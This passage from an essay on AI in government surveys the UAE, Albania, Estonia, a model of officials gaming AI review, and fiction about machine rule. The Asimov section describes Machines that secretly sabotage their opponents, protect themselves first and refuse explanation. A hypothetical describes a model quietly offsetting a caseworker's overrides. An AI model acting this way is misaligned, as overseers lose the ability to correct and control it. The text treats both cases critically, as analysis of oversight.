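The United Arab Emirates has no elected legislature that can hold its government to account. Half of the forty members of its Federal National Council are appointed, voters selected by the rulers choose the other half, and the council only advises on bills. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and revise laws. The system was meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings, public services and data on how laws affect people and the economy, and then suggest changes. At the launch, officials forecast that it would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

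If the system works as planned, the Emirati government may notice a harmful law sooner than many democracies would. But the people harmed by the law would still have no way to force a change, which democratic feedback also requires. For example, a government could decide that a new rule was working as intended even after its own data showed that migrant workers were losing wages under it.

A democracy that adopted the same system would face a different problem, because much of the time it takes to pass a law goes on hearings, consultation and amendments, which is when opponents find out what a bill would do. A 70 percent cut in the time officials spend comparing statutes would be welcome, as long as parliament did not lose the same share of its time to object.

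Albania's project was mostly an announcement. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website that helped people obtain official documents. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The software had no formal authority, and any decision it made would legally be Rama's.

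The promise about corruption was also weaker than it sounded. Software can't be bribed, but people decide what a tender must contain, which data the software uses and how it scores the bids. In December 2025 prosecutors put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender rigging.

Rama's later plan would affect parliament more. In October 2025 he announced 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members in Albania's 140-seat parliament, to take notes in sittings and suggest replies to the opposition. If the assistants worked, the governing party would have analysis that the opposition lacked, and its members would rely on software controlled by the executive they are supposed to question.

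The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that opposes purely automated political decisions. A rule like that is easy to satisfy, and Albania's decree arguably would, because a human is responsible on paper. The rule would also need to cover how often the responsible person changes the software's proposal, and what happens when they do.

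### Learning what passes review

A tool that checks bills against existing law could also help a government find a version of a bad policy that passes. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) studies this danger in public administration with a mathematical model. In the model, lawmakers set safeguards, a well-meaning government brings AI into its administrative decisions, and then a successor who may want to escape legal limits takes over.

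AI produces uncertain judgments, so a government that wants defensible decisions has to use thresholds, written criteria and records to turn them into a clear "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". These rules help overseers spot violations, but they also help an official revise a flagged plan and resubmit it. An executive who wanted to target opponents would no longer have to persuade many officials, and might only have to keep revising the plan until it passed.

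In slightly simplified notation, the chance that a hostile government finds a harmful plan that passes review and stays in force is

P = 1 − exp(−(b + kxs))

where x is the share of administration that uses the review system, s is how standardised its criteria are, b is the risk that exists without it, and k is how easily insiders can exploit it. Open lawbreaking is a separate route to the same end, and standardised records make it less likely to succeed. If L is the chance that it does succeed, the chance that either route works is 1 − (1 − L)(1 − P).

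The table uses invented values, with b = 0.1, k = 1 and x = 0.8.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (L) | Abuse that passes review succeeds (P) | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 39% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 56% | 65% |

The first step towards standard rules lowers the total risk because it stops a good deal of open abuse. The next step stops little more but makes the boundary easier to learn, so the total risk rises again. Peterson proves that the risk can switch from falling to rising at most once as standardisation increases, provided that each step deters less additional open abuse than the one before. The model also implies that a temporary push for efficiency can leave lasting damage, because later democratic governments may undo only part of what they inherit.

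Peterson used no data from real governments, and the model assumes that standard criteria help insiders learn. It adds an account of when that effect would outweigh the benefits. It is unknown whether any real ministry is near that point. A successor with a firm majority could also rewrite the rules or replace the judges, as Erdoğan's government did in Turkey, so the danger mainly concerns governments that want to look lawful.

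Opponents can learn from clear rules too. Doctors' lobbyists defeated the Medicare fee cuts partly because anyone could calculate them in advance. Peterson's model accounts for this by separating records that help overseers, which always lower the risk, from predictable criteria that help insiders, which raise it. In practice, this means keeping the records and limiting repeated attempts to pass review. A ministry might be allowed to submit each proposal to the review system only a few times, and a parliamentary committee could see every version the system flagged. Australian officials would have found it harder to tell Cabinet that Robodebt needed no new legislation if the proposal had arrived with its earlier drafts attached.

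### Should legislatures approve the government's AI?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes involving Congress earlier. The US Senate confirms department heads because they have so much power. The proposal argues that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

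Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use an AI system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results and its safeguards, and specify who could use it and for what purposes. Congress could demand changes and would then pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. Congress could also set an expiry date and specify which updates needed new approval. Officials who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Agencies could develop and test systems without permission, and Congress would approve narrow, specialised AI in advance.

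LawAI argues against relying on general rules mainly because no legislature can foresee every choice that goes into such a system. Congress could judge a finished system more easily than write rules for every possible one, much as senators question a nominee without first defining good character in a statute.

The proposal's greatest strength is that the AI system would stay off unless Congress acted, whereas Social Security and Medicare payments continue by default. Gridlock, which usually favours whoever is already in control, would therefore protect citizens from new uses of AI against them. It could also keep useful tools from investigators for years, and LawAI accepts that a polarised Congress might weaken the state in this way.

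Congressional approval is a weaker check when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Once the system was running, Congress could withdraw its permission only by passing another law, which the president could veto. An expiry date on the permission solves that problem, because the president would need new votes to keep the system. In a parliamentary democracy, the government normally commands a majority, so a vote would constrain it less. Requiring two-thirds support, or the consent of an opposition-led committee, would come closer to what LawAI wants.

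Legislators also need a way to check what they are told. Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a false description, and Congress could approve an AI system the same way. LawAI therefore proposes a research office under Congress's sole control, with separate majority and minority staff and some shared staff. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995. The new office would need the right to test the actual system, because a minority party could do little with results the executive had chosen.

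As written, the proposal would have missed both welfare scandals. Robodebt was simple arithmetic and the Dutch model was a narrow tool for selecting claims, so the exemption for narrow AI might well have covered them even if benefits had been on the list of protected uses. Requiring approval for every such system would overwhelm any legislature. A workable compromise might require approval for any software, however simple, that issues debts or penalties to more than 10,000 people a year. Robodebt would have passed that threshold within months, and its lawyers' doubts about averaging would have been hard to hide from a committee with the power to request them.

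## Estonia: automation and public trust in a digital state

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, has automated more of its everyday government than almost any other democracy. More than 98 percent of tax returns are filed online, and when divorce applications went online in December 2024, the government announced that every state service was digital. If automation weakened democratic control wherever it spread, the damage should have appeared in Estonia by now. Estonian voters, courts and ministers can still change what the software does, but some agencies have used it to watch people without a clear legal basis.

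### From identity card to automatic benefit

Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and since 2002 the state has issued identity cards with a chip. The chip holds two secret keys, each with its own PIN. The holder uses one to prove their identity and the other to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. People can also identify themselves by phone, with a special SIM card (Mobile-ID) or a privately run app (Smart-ID).

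Estonian government agencies each keep their own records instead of sharing a single database, and since 2001 they have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. For example, if the Social Insurance Board needs a child's address, its server signs and encrypts a request and sends it to the population register's server, which checks that the board is allowed to make that kind of request and returns the address. Both servers keep a time-stamped record of the exchange. X-Road controls which agencies can request data, but it can't check whether the official making the request has a good reason.

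Estonia relies partly on its citizens to notice when officials misuse their records. The data tracker, a page on the state portal, lists which agencies have looked up a person's records and when, which makes it easier to spot misuse that would otherwise be invisible. Anyone who sees a strange entry can ask the agency to explain it or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. The authorities have fined police officers who looked people up out of curiosity. But the tracker covers only the registers that have joined it.

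The same data let the state pay some benefits without an application. When parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Board's software works out which family benefits they qualify for and sends them an offer to confirm. Pensioners who live alone on a small pension get a yearly allowance automatically. The software goes by registered addresses, so a widow whose grandson has moved out but is still registered at her address could miss the allowance. Because she never applied, she would get no refusal letter and might not know there was anything to contest.

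All these systems run fixed rules, which programmers translate from laws and regulations. Estonia uses machine learning for narrower jobs. The Unemployment Insurance Fund has a model that estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work, which helps counsellors decide who needs the most attention. The farm subsidy agency uses another to determine from satellite images whether farmers have mown their grassland. The "robot judge" that foreign newspapers reported in 2019 never existed.

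Elections still change how much the software pays in benefits. In 2022 parliament raised the monthly allowance for families with three to six children to €650. The coalition that took office after the March 2023 election cut it to €450 from January 2024, over fierce opposition, and the Social Insurance Board paid the new amount. If the opposition had won the election, those families would probably have kept the €650.

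### Voting from home

Internet voting began in 2005. Voters download an application to a computer and identify themselves with a card or phone. The application encrypts the choice, and the voter signs the encrypted vote, much as a postal voter puts a plain envelope inside a signed one. Officials remove the signatures before they decrypt the votes, and decryption requires several people to combine their parts of the key. For a short time after voting, people can use a phone to check that the server has stored their vote correctly.

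A relative or employer could be watching when someone votes at home. Estonia therefore lets people vote online as often as they like during the voting period and counts only the last vote. They can also replace their online vote with a paper one. The president challenged this arrangement in 2005, and the Supreme Court upheld it before the first online election.

In Estonia's parliamentary election of March 2023, 51.1 percent of voters voted online, compared with 41.7 percent in the 2024 European election, according to the *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) by ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring body. In the local elections of October 2025, 270,818 of 594,117 voters, or 45.6 percent, voted online, according to the election office's page *Local elections 2025* on Valimised.ee. In the 2021 local elections the share was 46.9 percent, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung,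 a German political foundation.

The biggest change to those local elections was a constitutional amendment unrelated to software. Parliament had taken local voting rights from most residents who are citizens of countries outside the EU, mainly Russians. The foundation counted 29,443 people in Tallinn who lost the vote, more than 8 percent of the city's former electorate.

### Trust in the state and trust in the ballot

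Estonians trust the police far more than they trust politicians. Emor's *Avalik arvamus riigikaitsest* (2026), a survey of 1,372 people for the defence ministry, gives these percentages:

| Institution | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 86 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 85 |
| Courts | 70 | 72 | 71 | 66 | 65 |
| Government | 59 | 57 | 43 | 40 | 42 |
| Parliament | 50 | 51 | 37 | 35 | 36 |
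| Prime minister | 53 | 52 | 30 | 35 | 34 |

Trust in the government and parliament fell by 14 points each between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, although people were using much the same digital services. More likely causes are the tax rises Kaja Kallas's government introduced soon after winning the 2023 election and the scandal over her husband's business links with Russia. Trust in the police, who depend on the same digital systems, did not fall. Good online services don't seem to make people trust their politicians, and there is no sign that automation caused the decline.

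Voters have punished unpopular politicians in elections. The governing parties lost ground in the October 2025 local elections, which the conservative party Isamaa won (Morwinsky, Pääru and Kremser, *Local elections in Estonia*, 2025). By May 2026, the two coalition parties' combined support was at a record low of 12 percent of voters (Via Baltica, *Estonia*, 2026). The parliamentary election due in 2027 will show how much state policy changes with the government.

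Trust in internet voting depends heavily on which party a voter supports. Ehin and Solvak (2023), in *Valimiste ja valimistehnoloogia usaldamine*, put overall trust at roughly 60 to 70 percent over the years, with a significant drop in 2023. Supporters of the parties that formed the government that year (Reform, the Social Democrats and Estonia 200) trusted internet voting much more than supporters of the opposition parties (Isamaa, the Centre Party and the nationalist EKRE). Opposition supporters' distrust did not spread strongly to elections in general. In a poll that EKRE commissioned in April 2023, 38 percent of respondents considered online voting unreliable.

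The opposition parties told ODIHR that internet voting is not politically neutral, because the governing side won the online vote in 2023 while the opposition won the paper vote. But a party that tells its supporters not to trust online voting will get fewer online votes, even if every vote is counted correctly. ODIHR found claims of fraud unsubstantiated. If people mainly trust the system when their side wins, an opposition victory in 2027 should raise trust among Isamaa's voters and lower it among Reform's.

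Researchers disagree about what this trust depends on. In *State versus Technology*, Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets analysed post-election surveys and found that trust in institutions predicted both trust in internet voting and its use much better than trust in technology did. *Trust in government or in technology?* (2025), which included an online experiment, found that trust in the technology mattered more when people chose between voting online and in person. These results could both hold if people consider voting online only when they trust the state, and then choose based on their view of the technology.

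### A weak key in 750,000 cards

On 30 August 2017, a team led by Czech researchers warned Estonia that the chips in about 750,000 identity cards generated weak keys, a flaw the chip's manufacturer had known about since February. With enough computing power, someone who knew a card's public key could work out its private key and then sign documents or vote as its owner.

The government told the public about a possible security weakness in ID cards on 5 September, less than six weeks before local elections. The next day the National Electoral Committee decided to go ahead with internet voting. EKRE appealed, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeal that month. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections* explains that the committee had the right to cancel online voting if it could not guarantee security, but did not have to do so over a possible weakness.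 About 32 percent of voters voted online that October. In early November, after the researchers published their method, the government suspended the affected cards until their owners installed new keys, which most could do from home.

The state disclosed the flaw within a week and closed it in about two months, and no one has found evidence that it was exploited. But no citizen could have noticed a weak key, so the warning had to come from outside experts. The repair was quick because the chips could also run a different, sound method of encryption. The state also had Mobile-ID and paper ballots to fall back on. It still held an election with cards it knew to be weak, because it judged that breaking many of them would cost an attacker too much.

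### Complaints about internet voting

In March 2023 EKRE asked the courts to annul the online votes in the parliamentary election, which made up more than half of all votes. The Supreme Court of Estonia denied the complaints, mainly because the party had missed a three-day deadline. The deadline runs from the official act, such as confirming the result, not from the day someone learns of a problem. The court's reason for the short deadline is sensible, since a new parliament can't take office until the disputes are over. But the deadline suits software badly, because a programming error may take weeks to find.

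In the same judgment, the court told parliament to set more of the rules for online voting itself. Most of them were in orders from election officials, and the judges wrote that even people with good legal knowledge could struggle to get an overview of them. The court had already asked for clearer rules in 2019. Parliament amended the law in May 2024, five years after that first request and about fourteen months after this judgment. Members of parliament told ODIHR that the amendments essentially moved existing rules into the statute.

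Anyone can observe an Estonian election, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that observers can complain only about violations of their own right to observe. If they find a fault in the voting system, they can't go to court on the public's behalf to have it examined. They also can't run their own checks on the system. ODIHR concluded that these limits prevent them from observing online voting in any meaningful way, and recommended giving them a right to complain in the public interest.

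Observers can win in court when their own rights are at stake. In June 2025 the electoral committee had police remove two observers from a meeting about the security features of paper ballots. The full Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) ruled that the committee had no legal basis for closing the meeting, although it could forbid recording. The ruling came in December, two months after the election for which the meeting was held.

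Parliament can also scrutinize online voting. In December 2025 members questioned the prime minister about research by Tarvo Treier of Tallinn University of Technology. According to their question, *E-hääletamise auditeerimissüsteemi puudujäägid* (2025), the tool that auditors use to check online votes had missed a considerable share of possible errors, such as added "ghost votes". Such a gap weakens the assurance that an audit provides, though it isn't evidence that anyone added votes.

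Officials have also refused to automate further. In 2025 the electoral committee narrowly voted against phone voting because of doubts about how to audit it, according to Baltic News' *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025). A voter who wanted phone voting complained, and the Supreme Court sided with the committee.

EKRE, the Centre Party and Isamaa, the three parties most critical of internet voting, governed together from April 2019 to January 2021 and kept it. They may have cared less about the issue in office, or disagreed about what to do. But they had the votes in parliament to restrict internet voting, so their keeping it doesn't show that the system was beyond political control.

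### Number plates and bank statements

The Estonian police had access to more than 200 cameras that automatically read the number plates of passing cars. Unlike the speed cameras in the debate over perfect enforcement, these did not issue fines. In spring 2025 the press and legal experts began asking what law allowed the police to collect the data. ERR News' *Interior minister* reported that the chancellor of justice, Ülle Madise, said collecting it required a law. The chancellor is an independent official who checks whether laws and agencies comply with the constitution.

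The interior minister, Igor Taro, suspended police use of license plate recognition cameras on 14 May. A parliamentary committee asked for more precise rules on 3 June, according to the prime minister's account in NordenBladet. Parliament rejected one bill and passed another, which the president signed later that year. ERR News' *PPA ready to reintroduce license plate recognition cameras* reported that the police were preparing to switch the system back on.

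The police said the cameras helped them solve drug crimes and car thefts and respond to possible suicides. Their own review found that officers had used the data as intended and deleted it on time, but that the police needed to justify their searches more clearly and put up better signs. The previous interior minister, Lauri Läänemets, conceded that no law regulated the cameras but said he would have left them on, according to ERR News' *Former interior minister would not have suspended license plate camera use*.

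Once the issue was public, the state stopped the practice within weeks and parliament wrote rules within months, but getting the issue noticed took far longer. In ERR News' *Former justice chancellor* (2025), one of Madise's predecessors recalls telling parliament between 2002 and 2007 that police surveillance needed much more precise regulation. Drivers got clearer rules, but the cameras stayed, much as they did in France.

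That summer Madise reported a similar problem with bank accounts. Agencies had been using the enforcement register, a system built for debt collection, to look at people's bank data without their knowledge or a proper legal basis. They had made tens of thousands of enquiries in a year, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. European Ombudsman's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025), a summary of her television interview, puts the number of statements viewed without a legal basis at 2,000.

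These cases are awkward for a country known for letting citizens see who has looked at their data. Niu found fewer recorded AI failures in countries with better online services, but a low number of recorded failures in Estonia would not have revealed either problem. The chancellor could investigate without waiting for a complaint, which matters most when the people affected don't know that anything has happened to them.

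### How much other countries can learn from Estonia

Estonia is good evidence that a state can automate a great deal without hollowing out its democracy. An election changed what families received, a minister switched off a police system, and a court made parliament rewrite the voting law, although slowly.

Other countries may find Estonia's example hard to copy. In a state this small, the officials, researchers and journalists who follow these systems often know one another, which probably helped with the quick repair in 2017. It also means that few experts are independent of the system they are asked to judge. Larger countries have more outside experts, but also many more agencies, suppliers and old databases to connect.

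Trust may also have come before the technology. About 2 percent of voters voted online in 2005, and the share did not pass half until 2023. By then people had long used the same ID cards for banking and taxes. If Romanov and colleagues are right that trust in institutions comes first, a distrusted government could buy the same software and find that few people wanted to use it.

Most Estonian systems carry out rules that parliament or a ministry has written. When parliament changed the family allowance, for example, programmers could replace one number with another. The most important limit of the Estonian case is therefore that it provides much more evidence about automating fixed rules than about learned models.

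### AI in government in 2026

Estonia is now trying to move beyond fixed rules. Since October 2026, Luukas Ilves has been the council member in charge of bringing AI into the public sector at Eesti.ai, the national AI programme, according to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026).

Part of the programme is still being planned. Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026) reported that in October the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister's government, sought a company to build a €10 million training platform for at least 100,000 people. Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reported that a week later, before the money was spent, the education ministry publicly asked why the state could not use the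 learning portals it already had.

The most unusual project would give AI agents their own identity codes. The government announced it in June, and the aim is to track decisions made by AI systems, according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). In November the government approved the codes despite criticism. Each code would link an agent to a particular person and show which of them had acted, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

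The agents' codes would extend Estonia's practice of recording who did what, and they would make it harder to blame an unnamed machine. If agencies used such agents, the data tracker could list an agent's code next to the name of the official responsible for it. But that official might have no real control over the agent. Someone whose agents handled 5,000 cases a day could be responsible for all of them without having read any. To judge whether an agent's search was justified, a citizen would also need to see the reason for it, and the police review found that officers had too often failed to explain their reasons for searches.

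## Fiction about machines that rule behind human officials

Novelists were imagining officials with no real control over their machines long before any government had such software. Their stories can serve as early scenarios because they describe who still holds office, what the machine decides, why people put up with it and whether anyone could take back control.

### Committees and presidents with little to decide

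The oldest of these stories is *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), by the English novelist E. M. Forster. Its characters live alone in underground rooms, where one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. A Central Committee still governs, publishes the rulebook and can condemn people to die on the surface. But when it abolishes the breathing masks people need outdoors, the narrator explains that the Committee only announced the change, yielding to pressure nobody could trace. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, since each engineer has learned only part of the instructions its designers left.

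Vashti, a lecturer, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus that her music has developed gasping noises. The committee promises to fix the problem shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is already talking to, which will forward hers in its turn. The Mending Apparatus committee refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained.

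The music stays broken, and Vashti comes to hear the gasps as part of the tune. Others get used to stinking bath water and mouldy fruit. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) connects this to their older habit of settling for whatever is "good enough". Discontent spreads only when beds around the world fail to appear on the same day. Even then, people first suspect that someone is meddling with the Machine. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Later the whole system fails, and nearly everyone dies.

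Much of Forster's story has real counterparts. Complaints about Robodebt also went through the departments that ran it, and claimants rarely heard that others had won on the same point. Forster's idea that people tolerate slow decay but protest at a sudden failure fits how quickly English students forced a change to their exam grades. Losing the skill to run things by hand is also a real danger. His least realistic assumption is that a single machine does everything and has no substitute. In Estonia, for example, voters could still use paper ballots when the country's identity cards turned out to have weak cryptographic keys.

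Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked for General Electric, set his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), in a United States where machines do almost all the work. A computer called EPICAC XIV calculates what the country should produce and how many people it needs in each occupation. The elected president, a handsome television performer, reads out speeches praising the computer. A State Department official reflects that politics and government now exist side by side but hardly touch, which is very close to hollowing out.

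People accept the arrangement in *Player Piano* partly because it keeps them housed, insured and well supplied with appliances. Those who have lost their jobs can join the army or a public works corps, but neither produces much that anyone needs, so they would gain little by striking. They are not poor, but they have lost most of the implicit feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Near the end of Vonnegut's novel, rebels take over the city of Ilium and smash its machines. Their leaders then find a crowd happily repairing a soft-drink dispenser. Unlike Forster's characters, these people can still repair machines, but they use that skill to rebuild what they have just destroyed. If real voters behaved the same way, a party that promised to switch the systems off might win an election and then lose its support as soon as it kept the promise.

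Vonnegut's president, who reads out a computer's decisions, resembles the "passthrough" politicians that Duvenaud predicts and the Ming emperors who approved answers their secretaries drafted on slips. But the emperors could write a different answer in red ink, while Vonnegut's president hardly seems to have the ability or the staff to overrule the computer.

### An election with one voter

Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955) is set in November 2008. Theory and Practice's *‘Franchise’ (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025) points out that election campaigns still go on, but only one person votes. A computer called Multivac chooses Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, as the most representative American. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), Multivac already has most of the economic and political data and needs a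 person only for social influences it can't measure. It questions Muller for three hours and works out who has won every national, state and local election.

Muller never chooses a candidate. The only question he remembers is what he thinks of the price of eggs, and The Forward notes that he didn't know what they cost. He still goes home proud that the citizens have, through him, exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

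Asimov also explains how the country reached this point, in a passage that the law professor Daniel Solove quotes on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy. People were impatient for results, so they built machines that could project the winner from the first few votes. Better machines needed fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one voter. Computers had already begun projecting winners when Asimov wrote the story. On election night in 1952, with about 5 percent of the votes in, the UNIVAC computer predicted 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower, who won 442. The forecast was so surprising that the broadcaster CBS held it back.

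The last step is much harder to believe. In a close race, a poll of n randomly chosen voters has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points, which is 1.6 points for 1,000 people and 50 points for one. Multivac also has its own forecast. If that forecast has a standard error of s and the single voter's answer has one of v, the best way to combine them gives the voter a weight of

w = s² / (s² + v²)

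With s = 3 and v = 50, the weight is 9/2,509, or about 0.4 percent. An answer 50 points away from the forecast would move it by less than 0.2 points, so Muller would almost never change who won. An official in the story tells him that Multivac can estimate everyone else's mind from his, but if that isn't true, his interview is only ceremonial.

Even a very good forecast can't replace an election, because people need the vote count to find out whether the forecast was right. American national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points in 2020, and pollsters learned this from the count. In Muller's country, an error of that size could keep the wrong party in office for decades without anyone noticing. Supporters of the losing side could not check the result, because officials keep the questions and answers secret to protect Multivac's staff from outside pressure.

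Critics mostly read the story as satire. Solove thinks its target is blind faith in technology, and sees the same faith in software that predicts who will repay a loan or commit another crime. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score from a program called COMPAS, although its maker kept the method secret. Solove is right that a defendant can't properly contest a score without knowing how the program produced it. But the court also ruled that the score could not determine a sentence, and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits. On paper, at least, judges still decided the sentence, whereas Multivac's answer was the election result.

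The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2017) puts more of the blame on how people prepare for new technology. In *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, she calls the story a technocrat's dream of smoothing out the wrinkles in democracy, and argues that designers build ever more powerful tools for democratic life but neglect the civic habits of the people who will use them. That neglect helps explain why nobody in the story demands a vote, though better habits alone would not give Muller's neighbours a way to check Multivac.

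### Machines that work around their opponents

People in "Franchise" hand over a decision willingly, but the machines in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), also deal with people who resist. The story is set in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines direct the world economy. The Machines hold no office. Vice-Co-ordinators govern the four regions under an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, who, an earlier story suggests, is secretly a robot. The Machines can't force anyone to follow their directions, but people follow them because war, unemployment and famine have ended. Like all of Asimov's robots, the Machines must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm.

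Byerley worries about small mistakes, such as 20,000 tons of surplus steel and a canal two months late. The head of research tells him that the Machines can't be wrong and that no human could check them anyway, because engineers used each generation of machine brains to design the next, ten times over. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation".

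Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists who resent taking orders from computers, are ignoring the Machines' directions to discredit them. He plans to ban the society and bar its members from responsible jobs. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that the plan will fail. She says the Machines already allow for disobedience and caused the mistakes on purpose so that the society's members would lose their positions. According to her, the Machines now read the First Law as a duty to protect humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves first because humanity depends on them.

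Software could learn to compensate for disobedience without any such plan. Suppose a ministry trains a model to keep benefit payments at an average of €500, and one caseworker always adds 10 percent to what the model recommends. The model could learn to recommend about €455 to her, which she would raise to about €500. An auditor would see that she had changed every recommendation and might conclude that she was in charge. The auditor would discover that her changes made no difference only by comparing her final payments with those of colleagues who never change anything. Counting how often officials overrule a system therefore doesn't show that they control it.

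Asimov's Machines remove their opponents, but nothing similar happened in the Australian, Dutch, English or Estonian cases. In those cases, people misled ministers and ignored rulings, and the software had no aims of its own. To do what the Machines do, a system would need a goal that its opponents threatened and enough influence over contracts and jobs to act on that goal.

Asimov puts one limit on the Machines. They can't replace the buyers who grade cotton by touch, because the buyers can't explain what they are feeling for, so there is no data to give a Machine. This limit has weakened since 1950. A model can now learn a skill from thousands of graded samples without anyone stating the rule, although someone still has to measure the samples.

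### Is it a happy ending?

Byerley finds Calvin's explanation horrible because it means humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that humanity never had a say, because economic forces, the weather and the fortunes of war always decided its future, and that the machines now understand those forces and can prevent wars.

*Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (Reger, 2025) connects her view to Asimov's belief in central systems that make people cooperate, even against their inclinations. In 1987 Asimov wrote that someone was always going to govern him, and that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. The fan site Asimov Reviews calls his attitude paternalistic because he thought well-programmed computers could be kinder about our future than we are. Asimov published the story five years after Hiroshima,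 when a guarantee against another world war was very appealing.

Calvin's claim that people never had a say is too strong. French drivers got a speed limit changed, and Estonian voters changed what large families receive. The Machines also differ from the forces she lists, because they pick out the people who complain about them and take away their jobs, which a drought can't do. A distant bureaucrat works under laws that a court can enforce and a parliament can change.

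Her argument also can't be disproved, because she treats every apparent mistake as part of a plan. A faulty Machine, or one that secretly served World Steel's competitors, could have produced the same surplus steel and the same refusal to explain it. She admits that she is guessing from long experience. She even accepts that a rigid caste society might be best for humanity, and that the Machines would take people there without telling them. The ending is happy only if the Machines are infallible and benevolent, and nobody in the story can check either.

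Asimov later cast doubt on the machines' benevolence. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), as Reger recounts, two robots reason that they deserve the name "human" more than people do. By that reasoning, the unchanged laws of robotics now protect robots ahead of people. A real government that ordered its software to serve "the public" would have a similar problem, since somebody would have to define who belonged to the public and what counted as harm.

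### The Culture

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks made the most attractive case for rule by machines in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that anyone can call a referendum on anything, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. Machines usually carry out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and most of the artificial worlds. Nobody has to work, and there are no laws, although a drone follows any murderer for life to prevent another killing.

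Votes in the Culture can have large effects. Before its war with the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority that refused broke away and stayed neutral. The Culture is not hollow if the test is whether a different vote would have changed what happened. But its citizens cannot make a Mind obey them, and their votes count because the Minds choose to respect them. Banks describes humans aboard a starship as something between "passengers, pets and parasites", and writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their guests.

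A few of Banks's AIs turn out badly, and the Culture offers them redesign, a smaller role or exile. He assumes that most Minds enjoy existing and are glad to help, but concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their creators. His setting also makes kindness easier. Nothing is scarce, so the Minds give up little by being generous, and a ship or habitat that dislikes a decision can leave. On Earth, people and machines could end up competing for land and energy, and a citizen who left one automated state would have to move to another.

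Critics disagree about how far to trust this utopia. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) introduces the Culture by citing a friend who compared it to Thailand's street dogs, which come to look alike within a few generations whatever their original breeds. The comparison suggests that very different civilisations might end up like the Culture. Even if they did, that would show only that such a way of life spreads easily, not that its people could ever take back control. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale and identifies dark elements in it, perhaps including the beginnings of its own critique.

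### What a story can't settle

Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes how Horza, who fights the Culture in the first novel because he distrusts machine intelligence, gradually realises that he chose the wrong side. He is wrong because Banks made the Culture's machine Minds trustworthy. Another author could have written a novel in which the same doubts were justified, and neither book would be evidence about real machines.

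A story also cannot show how likely its future is. Asimov imagined a US election in November 2008 with a single voter, but more than 130 million Americans voted in the real one. Machines provide for everyone in both *Player Piano* and the Culture novels, but people are miserable in the first and mostly content in the second, largely because Vonnegut and Banks disagreed about whether people can be happy without necessary work.

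Asimov (1975), in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, defined science fiction as stories set in a society vastly different from our own because of changes in science and technology. A writer can therefore begin after the change. Forster never shows a committee first giving up a decision it could have kept, and Asimov covers the end of ordinary elections in a few sentences. A scenario for a real country has to include the transition, with the laws that parliament passed, the officials who lost their jobs and the people who went to court.

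## Three scenarios for one democracy, 2027 to 2045

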